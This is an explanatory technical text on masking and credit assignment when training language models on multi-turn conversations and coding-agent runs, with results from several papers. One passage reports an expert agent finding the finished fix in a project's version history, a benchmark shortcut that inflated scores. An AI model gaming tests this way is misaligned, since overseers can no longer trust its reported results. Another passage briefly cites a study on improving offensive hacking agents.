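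*One-Pass to Reason* claims in its abstract that the method preserves accuracy, but its experiments measured only speed and memory. The claim rests on the proof of equal loss, which is convincing for the loss itself. A test on mathematics problems would mainly have checked the software for bugs. Separate examples look like the better choice for a developer with short conversations or very long reasoning, since they need no special software and take little more compute.

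All-reply training on reasoning conversations also needs reasoning for every reply, and most existing chat data has none. Goru and colleagues generated it by giving GPT-4.1 mini the conversation so far and the finished reply, and having it write reasoning that could have led to that reply. The resulting dataset is usable for measuring speed but riskier as training material, because GPT-4.1 mini was given the answer in advance, and its reasoning may skip the search that a model without the answer has to do. Last-reply training needs reasoning for only one reply per conversation, which makes it easier to collect reasoning from a model that actually solved the problem.

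### Text that changes when software tokenizes it again

Histories can also differ in their tokens even when their text is identical, because the same string can often be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "spreadsheet" as "spread" followed by "sheet", while the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, has a single token for the whole word. If the software stores the reply as text and tokenizes it again for training, it trains the model on a token that the model never chose.

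In supervised training this seldom matters. The developer wants the model to produce the same text, and the tokenizer's usual split is a reasonable way to represent it. For earlier replies, the new split may even be the correct one, because chat software often stores a conversation as text and tokenizes it again at each turn. The model then receives its old replies in that form when it's in use.

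Splitting the same text into different tokens causes more trouble in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, because the reinforcement learning update needs the probability of the tokens the model drew. The different split may have a very different probability, so the training software can compute a low probability for a reply that was likely when the model generated it, or the reverse. The safest approach is to save the token IDs as the model generates them and train on those.

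Templates cause similar changes on a larger scale. One might remove a blank line at the start of a reply. Another might parse a tool call into a data structure and write it out again with different spacing. Even these small changes can make the history in a separate example differ from the history in a single pass. Developers can check for this by tokenizing a conversation both ways and comparing the token IDs.

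### Why separate examples can work better

The choice between one pass and separate examples can affect how well training works, as well as how much compute it takes, even if the two give the same loss when the histories match. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They were studying how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. One method was to let a 32-billion-parameter coding model attempt practice challenges, then fine-tune it on its successful runs. They considered training on each run whole, with the loss on all of the model's tokens, or cutting it into pairs of one prompt and one reply. They chose the pairs because their experiments had shown them to be "more effective", but they give no figures for the comparison.

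A likely explanation is the number of updates. Cutting up the runs gave 181 pairs. With the reported batch size of 16, one pass through the data takes 12 updates, so the five training passes take 60. Suppose the pairs came from 20 runs of about nine steps each. Whole runs would then fill only two batches per pass and give ten updates over five passes. With the same learning rate, the model trained on whole runs would have moved much less from its starting point and learned less, even though it would have seen the same targets the same number of times.

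Shuffling could add to this. Training on whole runs puts all the steps of one run into the same update, and neighboring steps in a hacking session look alike. Shuffling separate pairs spreads these steps over many updates, so each update draws on a wider range of challenges. Averaging the loss over pairs may also change the weight of short replies, as in the spreadsheet example.

The two datasets may also have contained different text. Wei and colleagues call their examples "single-turn" pairs, which could mean that each prompt held the full history or only the latest output. If the prompts held only the latest output, the model learned from a different context, and the equivalence would not apply.

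None of these explanations contradicts the equivalence, which holds only while the model's weights stay fixed. A fair test would use the same number of updates for both versions and give each reply the same weight in the loss under both. Until someone runs that test on this task, the result is a reason to try separate examples when the dataset is small, but only weak evidence that splitting itself helps.

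### What conversations with several turns add

The choice of mask matters only if the training data has conversations with several turns, and many open datasets consist mostly of single exchanges. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) measured what such conversations contribute. Their benchmark puts related requests and answers before a request from a standard test. The final request makes sense on its own, so a model can answer it with or without the earlier turns. A judge model then compares the two answers. If the earlier turns neither help nor hurt, the answer given within the conversation should win half the time.

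Most models scored below that. GPT-5 Chat's answers within a conversation won 40.2 per cent of the time against its own single-turn answers. Qwen3 8B was an exception at 53.2 per cent.

The researchers then made training data in much the same way. They took single prompts, had GPT-4.1 write related or reworded requests to go before them, and generated the replies with several models, including GPT-4.1. They continued the supervised training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 10,000 of these conversations, and separately added the same kind of data to its preference tuning, which trains a model to favor the better of two replies to the same prompt.

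| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Win rate against own single-turn answers | Following explicit instructions | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, original | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Supervised, with 10,000 conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference tuning, single-turn only | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference tuning, with 20,000 conversations | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Supervised training raised the win rate by almost 13 points, but the model got about five points worse at following instructions and at answering knowledge questions. Preference tuning raised the win rate by nine points without these losses. Graf and colleagues suspect that supervised training depends more on the quality of the model that wrote the data.

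The gain seems specific to conversations. In a comparison against a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, the supervised model's score rose by 14 points when it answered within a conversation and by one point when it answered the same requests alone. However, the training conversations closely resemble the test conversations, since both put loosely related requests before a final one that makes sense on its own. The result is weaker evidence about conversations in which the user corrects the model or reveals a problem bit by bit.

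Graf and colleagues varied the data and not the mask, so their experiment does not compare last-reply with all-reply training. The preference results do bear on the question, because preference tuning has a last-reply objective built in whenever both replies follow the same history. The method they used, Direct Preference Optimization, depends on the data only through

[log p(better reply) − log p₀(better reply)] − [log p(worse reply) − log p₀(worse reply)]

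where p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the model before preference tuning. Including the shared history would add the same amount to both brackets, and the subtraction would remove it again. The earlier replies therefore cannot be targets, whatever the mask says. If the pairs in this experiment shared their histories, a model can get much better at answering late in a conversation without any training on the earlier replies.

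### Training only the final answer

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) studies users who change their requirements in the middle of a task, and its method deliberately uses only the last reply as a training target. In one example, a user who is pricing four bags suggests two instead, then either accepts or drops the idea. The right answer is $150 if the user accepts it and $300 if not.

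In the study, eight models attempted 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use. The models solved 91.7 per cent when the whole task was in one message, and 55.4 per cent when the user spread the same information over several messages. If the user also proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell to 47.4 per cent, although the task was the same. In a group of ten models, about 60 per cent of the answers that went wrong only after a rejected proposal contained the rejected content.

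The training method uses two copies of the same model. The fixed teacher receives the complete, up-to-date task in a single message. The student receives the full conversation, including its own earlier replies, and generates a final answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. In effect, the student learns to answer as it would have if the user had stated everything clearly at the start. The student's earlier replies stay in the context but are not included in the loss.

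Training the earlier replies this way would in effect train the student to guess. When the student writes its second reply, the user has not yet given all the requirements, so a teacher given the complete task would push the student towards an answer based on facts the student does not have. To train those replies, the developer would need a teacher that is given only what the user has said so far.

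Averaged over four models and all task types, accuracy was 40.3 per cent before training, 47.4 per cent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 51.1 per cent after training with the teacher. Most of the teacher's advantage over supervised fine-tuning came from conversations in which the user accepted a change (50.9 against 43.0 per cent). After rejected changes, the two methods did equally well, at about 39 per cent. The comparison shows that the teacher's probabilities are a useful target, but the mask's contribution can't be determined from it because no version used that kind of target for every reply.

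The students also still did far worse than they could with a clear request. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 87 per cent of the tasks when it got all the information in one message, and 49 per cent when the user spread the information over several messages without changing any of it. Training raised the second figure to 54 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may come from the earlier replies. If the model makes a wrong assumption in its second reply, last-reply training can teach it to drop the assumption later, but does not directly train it to wait or ask before making it.

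## Agent runs that mix good and bad steps

A coding agent may need dozens of steps to fix one bug. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 62.5 steps per run in a sample used to check its data collection. A run that long can end in a working fix even though several commands failed along the way. Another run can reproduce the bug and find the right file but still end with a fix that fails the tests. Keeping only the runs that succeed therefore leaves mistakes in the training data and discards useful steps from failed runs.

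### Three treatments of the same coding runs

In *SWE-Mirror*, Wang, Zan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of handling the mistakes in successful runs. They took real bug reports and recreated each bug in a similar project that already had a working test environment. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude attempted 15,000 of these tasks three times each. The researchers kept the 6,431 runs that passed the tests and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

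Even the successful runs contained invalid function calls and wrong arguments. One of three treatments trained on every reply, including those with errors. Another deleted each step that contained an error. The third kept the whole run as context but masked the loss on the erroneous replies.

An error message from SWE-Lego illustrates the difference. An agent tried to view lines 345 to 381 of a file, and the tool returned an error because the last line had to be below 380. Suppose the agent then requested lines 345 to 379.

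| Treatment | Requests the model learns to write | What it reads before the corrected request |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all replies | Faulty and corrected | Faulty request and error message |
| Delete erroneous steps | Corrected only | Neither |
| Mask erroneous replies | Corrected only | Faulty request and error message |

Deletion trains the model to stop at line 379 when the history may not show how long the file is. Masking trains it to take the limit from the error message. Deletion and masking have the same targets, so any difference in their results must come from the history. Masking and training on all replies differ only in their targets, which must therefore explain any difference in their results.

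The mask also affects what the model does before any error. Suppose that from similar histories, Claude made a valid request 90 times and a faulty one 10 times. When the model is trained on all replies, the loss is lowest if it also makes faulty requests 10 per cent of the time. With the mask, the ten faulty requests don't count towards the loss, which is then lowest if the model makes only valid requests, choosing among them in the same proportions as Claude did. The mask filters single steps in the same way that keeping only the conversations that ended well filters whole conversations.

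### How much of the gain comes from the mask

Wang and colleagues tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. Masking beat the other two treatments at both model sizes and every amount of training data, and its lead grew with the number of runs. They plotted this comparison as curves and gave no figures for the other two treatments, so the figures below cover only untrained models and models trained with the mask.

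| Model | Runs used for training | Issues solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 1.0 |
| 7 billion | 512, all in the Rust language | 11.3 |
| 7 billion | 12,456 | 22.8 |
| 32 billion | None | 6.2 |
| 32 billion | 4,096 | 35.6 |
| 32 billion | 12,456 | 52.2 |

The larger model's rise from 6.2 to 35.6 per cent is measured against no training at all, so the 29.4 points include everything the model learned from imitating Claude. The mask accounts for an unknown part of them. The last row for each model also reflects changes other than more data. Almost half of the 12,456 runs came from a different set of tasks, and the models could read four times as much text in that test as in the comparison of treatments.

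In SWE-Lego, Tao and colleagues isolated the effect of error masking. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with and without masking, on about 18,000 runs by a much larger Qwen model. They also varied whether training started with short runs, which tend to come from easier tasks.

| Training | 8 billion (per cent solved) | 32 billion (per cent solved) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 23.2 |
| All replies | 39.4 | 48.8 |
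| All replies, short runs first | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Errors masked | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| Errors masked, short runs first | 42.2 | 52.6 |

For the larger model, ordinary training on all replies raised the score by 25.6 points, and masking added 3.0. For the smaller model, the gains were 31.8 and 2.4 points. When training started with short runs, masking added 2.2 and 2.0 points. Each gain from masking amounts to 10 to 15 issues out of 500 and could be luck. But the model trained with masking scored higher in all four pairs, which would happen only one time in sixteen if masking had no effect, and the curves in SWE-Mirror also suggest that masking helps.

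### What counts as an error

Both projects mainly mask errors that software can recognize. Wang and colleagues compute the loss only on replies that result in well-formed actions. Tao and colleagues use regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to find error messages in the environment's output. Either method still trains the model on a well-formed edit to the wrong function, so the results are more about clumsy tool use than poor judgment.

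An error message doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. A test that reproduces a bug is supposed to fail. Tao and colleagues list failing tests among the masked errors in their introduction, but their description of the method exempts errors that come from running tests or reproducing bugs. Without this exemption, the model could learn to run tests less often than the expert does. Suppose that after editing the code, the expert runs the tests 60 times and submits without testing 40 times, and that half of the test runs fail. Masking the failed runs would leave 30 test runs and 40 submissions as targets, so the model would learn to run the tests 43 per cent of the time instead of 60.

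Some bad steps cause no error message. Tao and colleagues noticed that their expert model sometimes looked up the finished fix in a project's version history. The lookup works and the run succeeds, so neither searching for errors nor filtering by outcome removes it. Before collecting the runs, they deleted the parts of the history that revealed the fix. The benchmark had the same leak until September 2025, and their larger model scored 57.6 per cent with the leak and 52.6 per cent without it. The scores in SWE-Mirror may therefore be somewhat too high, although the leak was present for all three treatments.

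A developer can also prevent some errors instead of masking them. Tao and colleagues had their software repair malformed requests, for example by shortening a line range that ran past the end of the file. Without these repairs, the average run took 66.6 steps instead of 62.5.

### Using failed runs

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) applied masking to failed runs in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. They started from a public collection of coding runs, 61 per cent of which had failed. They reviewed 20 runs by hand and classed at most 24 per cent of the steps in failed runs as mistakes.

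To find the bad steps, they had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step of a run as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it how the run ended. Labeling 5,000 runs cost $660. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on different combinations of 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs, masking only the harmful steps.

| Training data | Issues solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failed runs, all steps | 28.5 |
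| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
| Successful runs, all steps | 30.9 |
| Both, all steps | 28.5 |
| Both, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2 |
| Both, harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4 |

Training on failed runs alone, without a mask, gave the model 90 per cent of the improvement it got from training on successful runs. Both kinds of run seem to contain most of what such a model needs from the data, such as how to search a project and use the tools. But adding the failed runs to the successful ones without a mask lowered the model's score from 30.9 to 28.5 per cent.

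Masking the harmful steps in the failed runs turned that loss into a gain of 1.3 points over training on successful runs alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). This comparison also doubles the number of runs, so it measures the effect of adding masked failures, not of the mask alone. On identical data, the mask made a difference of 3.7 points for the combined set and just over one point for failed runs alone.

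The smaller figure has better support. Two evaluations of the same trained model could differ by up to 4.8 points, so Slinko and colleagues averaged seven evaluations per model. Two models trained from different random seeds still differed by 1.1 points on average. They report repeating training only in the comparison on failed runs, with three models trained without the mask and two with it. The confidence interval for that comparison is 0.4 to 1.8 points.

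The small effect is less surprising given how inaccurate the labels were. On 444 steps that people had also labeled, Claude identified only 28 per cent of the harmful steps, and about 40 per cent of the steps it labeled harmful were not harmful. Most of the bad steps in the failed runs were therefore probably still used as training targets.

### Does an error in the context teach recovery?

A model in use makes mistakes and then has to continue from a history that contains them. A model trained only on flawless runs has had no practice with such histories. Masking the loss on errors provides that practice, because the error stays in the context and the corrected step is a target. If this argument for keeping errors is right, runs that contain them should make better training material than clean ones.

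Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, tested this on agents that write code to analyze satellite data. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 12 tasks, with 100 runs per task, and tested them on 176 others. One version learned from error-free runs whose code people had checked. The other two learned from a larger model's successful runs, which included failed attempts and corrections, one with a loss on every reply and the other with the errors masked.

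| Training | 4 billion: tasks solved | 4 billion: steps with errors | 8 billion: tasks solved | 8 billion: steps with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 45.8 | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| Error-free runs | 33.5 | 57.4 | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| Runs with errors, unmasked | 37.5 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| Runs with errors, masked | 41.5 | 31.6 | 46.6 | 18.0 |

After training on error-free runs, both models made more errors per step than before any training. Training on runs that contained errors lowered the error rate sharply, even when the models learned to imitate the errors. Masking the errors lowered it by a further five to six percentage points for each model. Masking also raised the share of tasks solved by 4.0 points (seven tasks) for one model and 1.7 points (three tasks) for the other.

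This is the best evidence for the recovery argument, but the error-free runs also differed in other ways. Their reasoning was written by a model for code that people had already checked, and runs based on a checked solution probably varied less than runs in which the model worked out its own. The share of steps with errors is also an indirect measure of recovery, because it falls both when the agent stops repeating a failed command and when it makes fewer initial mistakes. A direct test would give each model the same histories, ending just after an error, and score its next step.

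SWE-Mirror's comparison of deletion and masking is better controlled because only the history differs, and masking did better there too. But the models could see only the five latest tool results during the test, so the comparison measures how they react to recent errors.

Contrary to this argument, the score fell from 32.2 to 29.4 per cent when Slinko and colleagues also masked harmful steps in the successful runs. Recoveries should be most common in successful runs, so masking the errors there should have helped, as it did in the other three projects. The difference probably comes from how the researchers identified the errors. The other projects relied on signals from the environment, such as error messages, while Slinko and colleagues used Claude to compare each step with its own estimate of the shortest path. Claude's instructions counted opening an irrelevant file as harmful. But an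 agent that doesn't know where a bug is has to open some irrelevant files, so masking those steps trains it to search less.

Still, Claude flagged only 4.1 per cent of the steps in successful runs, which seems too few to cause a drop of 2.8 points. An unlucky training run may explain part of it. In the satellite tasks, masking also slightly reduced the 8-billion model's overlap with the tools in the reference solutions, from 62.5 to 61.4 per cent, although the model solved more tasks. Together, these results favor masking only errors that the environment can confirm, though neither refutes the recovery argument.

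### One score for every step

Reinforcement learning can make a bad step less likely by giving it a negative weight, whereas a mask only stops the model from imitating it. The difficulty is that an outcome reward is a single score for the whole run. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several runs of the same task and computes for each one

advantage = (run's score − group average) / group standard deviation.

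Every token that the model wrote in the run then gets this advantage as its weight. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and half of the runs in a group succeed. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Two invented runs from such a group might look like this:

| Step | Run that succeeds | Weight | Run that fails | Weight |
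|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduces the bug with a test | +1 | Reproduces the bug with a test | −1 |
| 2 | Opens the faulty file | +1 | Opens an unrelated file | −1 |
| 3 | Makes an edit that crashes the program | +1 | Changes a function there | −1 |
| 4 | Reads the error and repairs the edit | +1 | Skips the test | −1 |
| 5 | Runs the test and submits | +1 | Submits | −1 |

Training on the successful run makes the crashing edit more likely, and training on the failed run makes reproducing the bug less likely. The second error cancels out here because both runs began by reproducing the bug, and that step's two weights add up to zero. The crashing edit appears only in the successful run, but over many runs its weights would average out too. A step then becomes more likely only if the runs that take it succeed more often than runs that do something else from the same point.

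Averaging works, but it can take many runs. If a crash lowers the chance of success from 60 to 50 per cent, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 runs with the crash and 200 without. If the agent always recovers, an outcome reward won't teach it to avoid the crash.

Ouyang and colleagues took the 4-billion-parameter model from their masked training and trained it further with GRPO and an outcome reward. Although every step in a run had the same weight, the share of tasks the model solved rose from 41.5 to 58.5 per cent, and the share of steps with errors fell from 31.6 to 10.3 per cent.

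They then added two corrections. The first changes the score so that a failed run earns partial credit for reading the right tool descriptions and completing parts of a reference solution, while a successful run loses a little for every step and every error. The second changes the weights of steps within successful runs. If the run scored above average, steps that caused errors get a weight of zero. If it scored below average, the steps after its last error get a weight of zero, so that training doesn't discourage the recovery.

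The model solved 63.1 per cent of the tasks with the new scores alone and 61.9 per cent with the new weights alone. With both, it solved 65.9 per cent, and only 6.1 per cent of its steps caused errors. Using both raised the share of tasks solved by 7.4 points, or 13 tasks, over plain GRPO. Plain GRPO had raised it by 17 points over no reinforcement learning.

In the table above, the second correction would set the weight of the crashing edit to zero. It would leave the −1 on the good first step of the failed run, because it applies only to successes. It also biases training against steps that cause errors, since they get no positive weight in above-average successes but keep their negative weight in failures. That is fine for careless mistakes, but it also trains the agent not to try commands that usually fail, which it may need to do to learn how an unfamiliar tool works.

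### Rewarding a change in belief

Auzina and colleagues gave each step its own reward in the game of 20 Questions. In the reinforcement learning that followed the supervised training of their two models, the software measured after every answer how probable the model considered the secret word. It did this by adding the words "Is the secret" to the history and reading off the probability that the model gave to the secret word as the continuation. If that probability is bₜ after question t, the change in belief is

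Δₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁.

Suppose the probability goes from 0.001 to 0.01 after the first question, to 0.008 after the second and to 0.08 after the third. The changes in its natural log are 2.3, −0.2 and 2.3. The method sets negative changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 0.1, so the three questions get 0.23, 0 and 0.23 points. Every question in a won game also gets 2 points. Each question loses 0.05 points, and repeated or invalid ones lose more. The software then compares each question's total with the totals for the same-numbered questions in the other 15 games about the same word, and uses the result as the weight for that question's tokens.

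This reward favors questions that narrow down the possible words efficiently, without anyone having to label which questions are good. Suppose 1,000 words are equally likely. A question that splits them in half raises the log-probability of the secret word by 0.69, whatever the answer. A question that is true of only 100 words raises it by 2.3 if the answer is yes, but nine times out of ten the answer is no, which raises it by only 0.1. On average, the second question earns about 0.33, less than half as much as the first.

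| Training | 1.7 billion: games won (per cent) | 4 billion: games won (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Then one advantage for the whole game | 16.5 | 24.4 |
| Then belief changes, with an advantage for each question | 24.8 | 33.7 |

Two other tables in the paper give the last figure as 35.7. The belief method beat the single advantage by 8 and 9 points on words that were not used in training. The last two rows differ in both the reward and the way the software compares games, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone. The models also got better at tasks outside the game. They solved more murder mysteries than the models trained with a single advantage, by 24.5 and 28.5 points, and were better at diagnosing customers' problems, by 5 and 11 points.

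The method can also misplace credit. The third question in one game may raise the secret word's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6 in log probability, while the third question in another game raises it from 0.001 to 0.01, a gain of 2.3. The other game's question earns more, although it may have been the more obvious one to ask, from a worse position. A question that makes a better one possible later also gets none of the later question's belief reward, only its share of the reward for winning.

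Setting negative changes to zero also has a drawback, because it rewards a model for letting its belief fall and rise again. Without that rule, the changes in a game add up to the difference between the last log-probability and the first, so the model gains nothing by doing this. With the rule, a model whose belief goes from 0.01 to 0.1, back to 0.01 and up to 0.1 again gets twice as much reward for these changes as one that stops after the first rise. Auzina and colleagues nonetheless found that training went better with the rule, because large negative changes could outweigh the reward for winning. Training collapsed when they raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 or more, and even at 0.1 the largest changes they observed, around 24, add more reward than a win.

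Another weakness is that the probability of a word can rise just because the word appears in the question. In sample games about the word "honeycrisp", the trained models often listed examples in their questions, and both won with a question that named honeycrisp alongside other apples. Naming candidates can be sensible, especially when it also counts as a guess, but the reward may encourage it more than is useful. The method also needs a known answer during training, and it is less suited to tasks such as writing software, where many solutions are correct.

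### Comparing steps taken from the same point

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), a method from 2025, does not need a known answer. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as grouping steps that start from the same environment state in different runs, then estimating from these groups which steps did better. It needs no second model to judge the steps and no extra runs.

Suppose half of all runs on a task succeed, and eight runs reach a point where the agent has edited the right function but has not yet tested the edit. Four run the tests first, and all four succeed. The other four submit at once, and two succeed. Submitting at once looks neither good nor bad compared with the 50 per cent average for the task. But the average for runs that reached this point is 75 per cent, so submitting at once is 25 points worse than that average and testing is 25 points better. Using the 75 per cent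 average removes the credit that both choices would otherwise share for the good steps before them.

The result depends on what counts as the same state. If the software compares only the latest screen or tool result, it may group a run that has already damaged another file with one that hasn't, and then attribute the effects of the earlier damage to the later step. If it compares full histories, long runs seldom match after the first few steps. In the five-step example, the two runs share a state before steps 1 and 2 but not before the crashing edit, so there would be nothing to compare that edit with. Small groups are also unreliable. With only eight runs, a difference between four successes and two can easily be due to chance.

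## Rewarding the last reply or the whole dialogue

GiGPO compares steps that different runs happen to take from the same point. In chat, software can create such comparisons deliberately by cutting a conversation off before one of the model's replies, having the model write that reply again, and letting the conversation continue to a second ending. Much reinforcement learning on chats uses a simpler method, which treats everything before the last reply in a recorded conversation as one prompt and scores only new versions of that reply.

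This shortcut combines two choices that people often confuse. Training improves only the last reply, and the model being trained did not write the earlier ones. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) varies the two choices separately and introduces REFUEL, a method that reverses both.

### Histories the model did not write

A history is borrowed if a person, another model or an older version of the model wrote the replies in it. When people use a model, it continues from its own earlier replies. A model trained on borrowed histories therefore receives an unfamiliar kind of input from its second reply onwards. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift.

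Agents trained only on error-free runs face one form of this mismatch. In chat, it can grow with the length of the conversation. If each reply has a 10 per cent chance of departing from what the writer of the recorded replies would have written, about a third of conversations (1 − 0.9⁴) will contain at least one departure before the fifth reply.

Conversations recorded with the model's starting version match its own histories at first, but less so as training changes the model. If training makes its replies longer, for example, the histories it encounters in use will be longer than the recorded ones. Keeping them matched requires recording new conversations as the model changes.

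### One round of REFUEL

REFUEL starts from an opening message in a dataset. It draws a conversation length of one to five turns and picks one of those turns at random. The model then holds the whole conversation with a user simulated by another language model. Next, REFUEL returns to the chosen turn, has the model write a different reply, and continues the conversation to the same length. A reward model, trained to predict which text people prefer, scores both complete conversations.

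In the spreadsheet example, suppose the software picks the second of three turns. In one version, the model proposes the fix that fails and repairs it in the third reply, and the conversation scores 0.6. In the other, the model asks to see the cell's contents and gives the right fix in the third reply, and the conversation scores 0.9. The two versions are identical before the second reply, so the difference of 0.3 is an estimate of how much better it was to ask.

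Training fits the model to that difference with a squared error:

L = ( (1/η) · [ log(p(y)/pₜ(y)) − log(p(y′)/pₜ(y′)) ] − [ R − R′ ] )²

Here y and y′ are the two replies at the chosen turn, R and R′ are the scores of the two complete conversations, pₜ is the probability under the model that generated the conversations, and p is the probability under the model being trained. The constant η controls how far the model moves in one round. At the start p equals pₜ, so both logarithms are zero and the loss in the example is 0.3², or 0.09. The loss falls to zero when the odds of asking rather than guessing have grown by a factor of e^(0.3η). With η = 1 that factor is 1.35, so if asking and guessing were equally likely at the start, the odds would end up at 57 to 43 in favor of asking.

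The formula follows from a standard result in reinforcement learning. Suppose the new model should earn as much reward as possible, with a penalty for moving away from the old one. The best new probability of a reply is then

p(y) = pₜ(y) · e^(ηQ(y)) / Z

where Q(y) is the average final score after reply y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is very hard to compute, because it covers every possible reply. But it is the same for all replies to one history, so it disappears when one logarithm is subtracted from the other. What remains is the bracket in the loss on one side and Q(y) − Q(y′) on the other. The software doesn't know Q, but R is one random sample of it. Minimizing a squared error pulls the prediction towards the average of its targets, so the luck in individual conversations cancels out over many pairs.

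Only the two replies at the chosen turn are training targets. The third replies in the example affect only the scores. REFUEL therefore trains one reply at a time, as last-reply training does, but it can choose any reply and scores it by how the conversation ended. As in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the shared history cannot be a target, but REFUEL can change the turn at which the two conversations diverge.

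Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. After T rounds on conversations of H turns, at least one of the models produced along the way falls short of a comparison model by at most an amount of the order of

H · √(1/T) + H · √(C · C′ · ε)

where ε is the average squared error of the fit, C is how many times more often the comparison model reaches some history than the model in training does, and C′ is the same ratio for single replies. The guarantee describes the mismatch in mathematical form, since a small error on the training conversations is worth little if C is large. For long texts such ratios can be enormous, so the formula is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting results.

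The extra conversations require more computation. With these random lengths and turns, the model in REFUEL writes an average of five replies for every pair it trains on, in addition to the simulated user's messages. Last-reply training on borrowed histories needs only two replies per pair. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which builds multi-turn training out of single-turn steps, describes REFUEL's need for paired conversations from each history as a drawback.

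### What each change adds

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, with conversations of up to five turns. They compared REFUEL with REBEL, their earlier method for single replies, which uses the same squared-error loss. REFUEL is in effect REBEL applied to every reply, with histories the model generated itself, so the four versions form a two-by-two table. Each trained model held 500 test conversations with the simulated user, and GPT-4 compared these with conversations by the model before fine-tuning. The figures are win rates in per cent, averaged over the five turns.

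| Replies that training improves | Borrowed history | Own history |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Every | 54.2 | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

Using the model's own conversation histories instead of borrowed ones added 2.7 points when only the last reply was trained and 2.5 points when every reply was. Training every reply instead of only the last added 2.7 points with borrowed histories and 2.4 points with the model's own. Each change helped about as much without the other, and together they added 5.1 points. The REFUEL figure is for two rounds of training, up from 56.3 after one round.

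These differences are small for a sample of 500 conversations. A single win rate near 55 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging over five turns reduces it by an unknown amount, because the five verdicts concern the same conversation. The standard error of the difference between two averages could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.1 points. None of the four steps reaches two standard errors, even if the standard error is 1.4 points. The full gain of 5.1 points exceeds two standard errors if the standard error is 1.4 points, but not if it is 3.1.

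Results from two other training methods give some support. With DPO, last-reply training won 51.6 per cent with borrowed histories and 53.7 with own histories, and every-reply training with borrowed histories won 52.7. With RLOO, which weights each reply by how its reward compares with that of the other samples, the figures in the same order were 44.3, 48.0 and 50.2. Using own histories and training every reply therefore each helped with all three methods. Gao and colleagues also conclude that methods with own histories consistently beat methods with borrowed ones, but their RLOO results contradict this, because training every reply on borrowed histories beat training only the last reply on own histories by 2.2 points.

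The results for each turn show where the averages come from. The last row is a much larger model without any of this training.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply, borrowed history | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Last reply, own history | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Every reply, borrowed history | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
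| Every reply, own history (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

Last-reply training on borrowed histories gave the best first replies of the four, but by the fourth turn its win rate was below 50 per cent, worse than no training. This is the pattern we would expect from the mismatch. The paper's most striking claim, that an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations, is based on leads of 4.2 and 3.2 points at the last two turns. Either lead could be due to chance, and the larger model was well ahead on average, with 61.2 per cent.

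### Differences besides authorship

The borrowed and own histories also differed in length. In the borrowed data for last-reply training, 54 per cent of conversations had a single turn and 3 per cent had five. With own histories, every length from one to five made up about 20 per cent. Combined with the random choice of turn, this gives very different amounts of practice at each depth:

| Training | Pairs on first replies (per cent) | Pairs on fourth or fifth replies (per cent) |
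|---|---|---|
| Last reply, borrowed history | 54 | 10 |
| Last reply, own history | 20 | 40 |
| Every reply, borrowed history | 72 | 3 |
| Every reply, own history (REFUEL) | 46 | 13 |

In last-reply training, the model got four times as much practice on late replies with its own histories as with borrowed ones, which could by itself explain why it did better late in a conversation. The user's messages also differed, because those in its own histories came from the simulated user that was also used in the test, while those in borrowed histories came from the dataset. The gain of 2.7 points may therefore have little to do with who wrote the model's earlier replies.

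Both every-reply versions had less practice on late replies than the last-reply versions with the same kind of history, but they still did better at the fourth and fifth turns, so more practice can't explain their advantage. A more likely reason is that they learned to write early replies that prepared for the later ones, or at least didn't make them worse.

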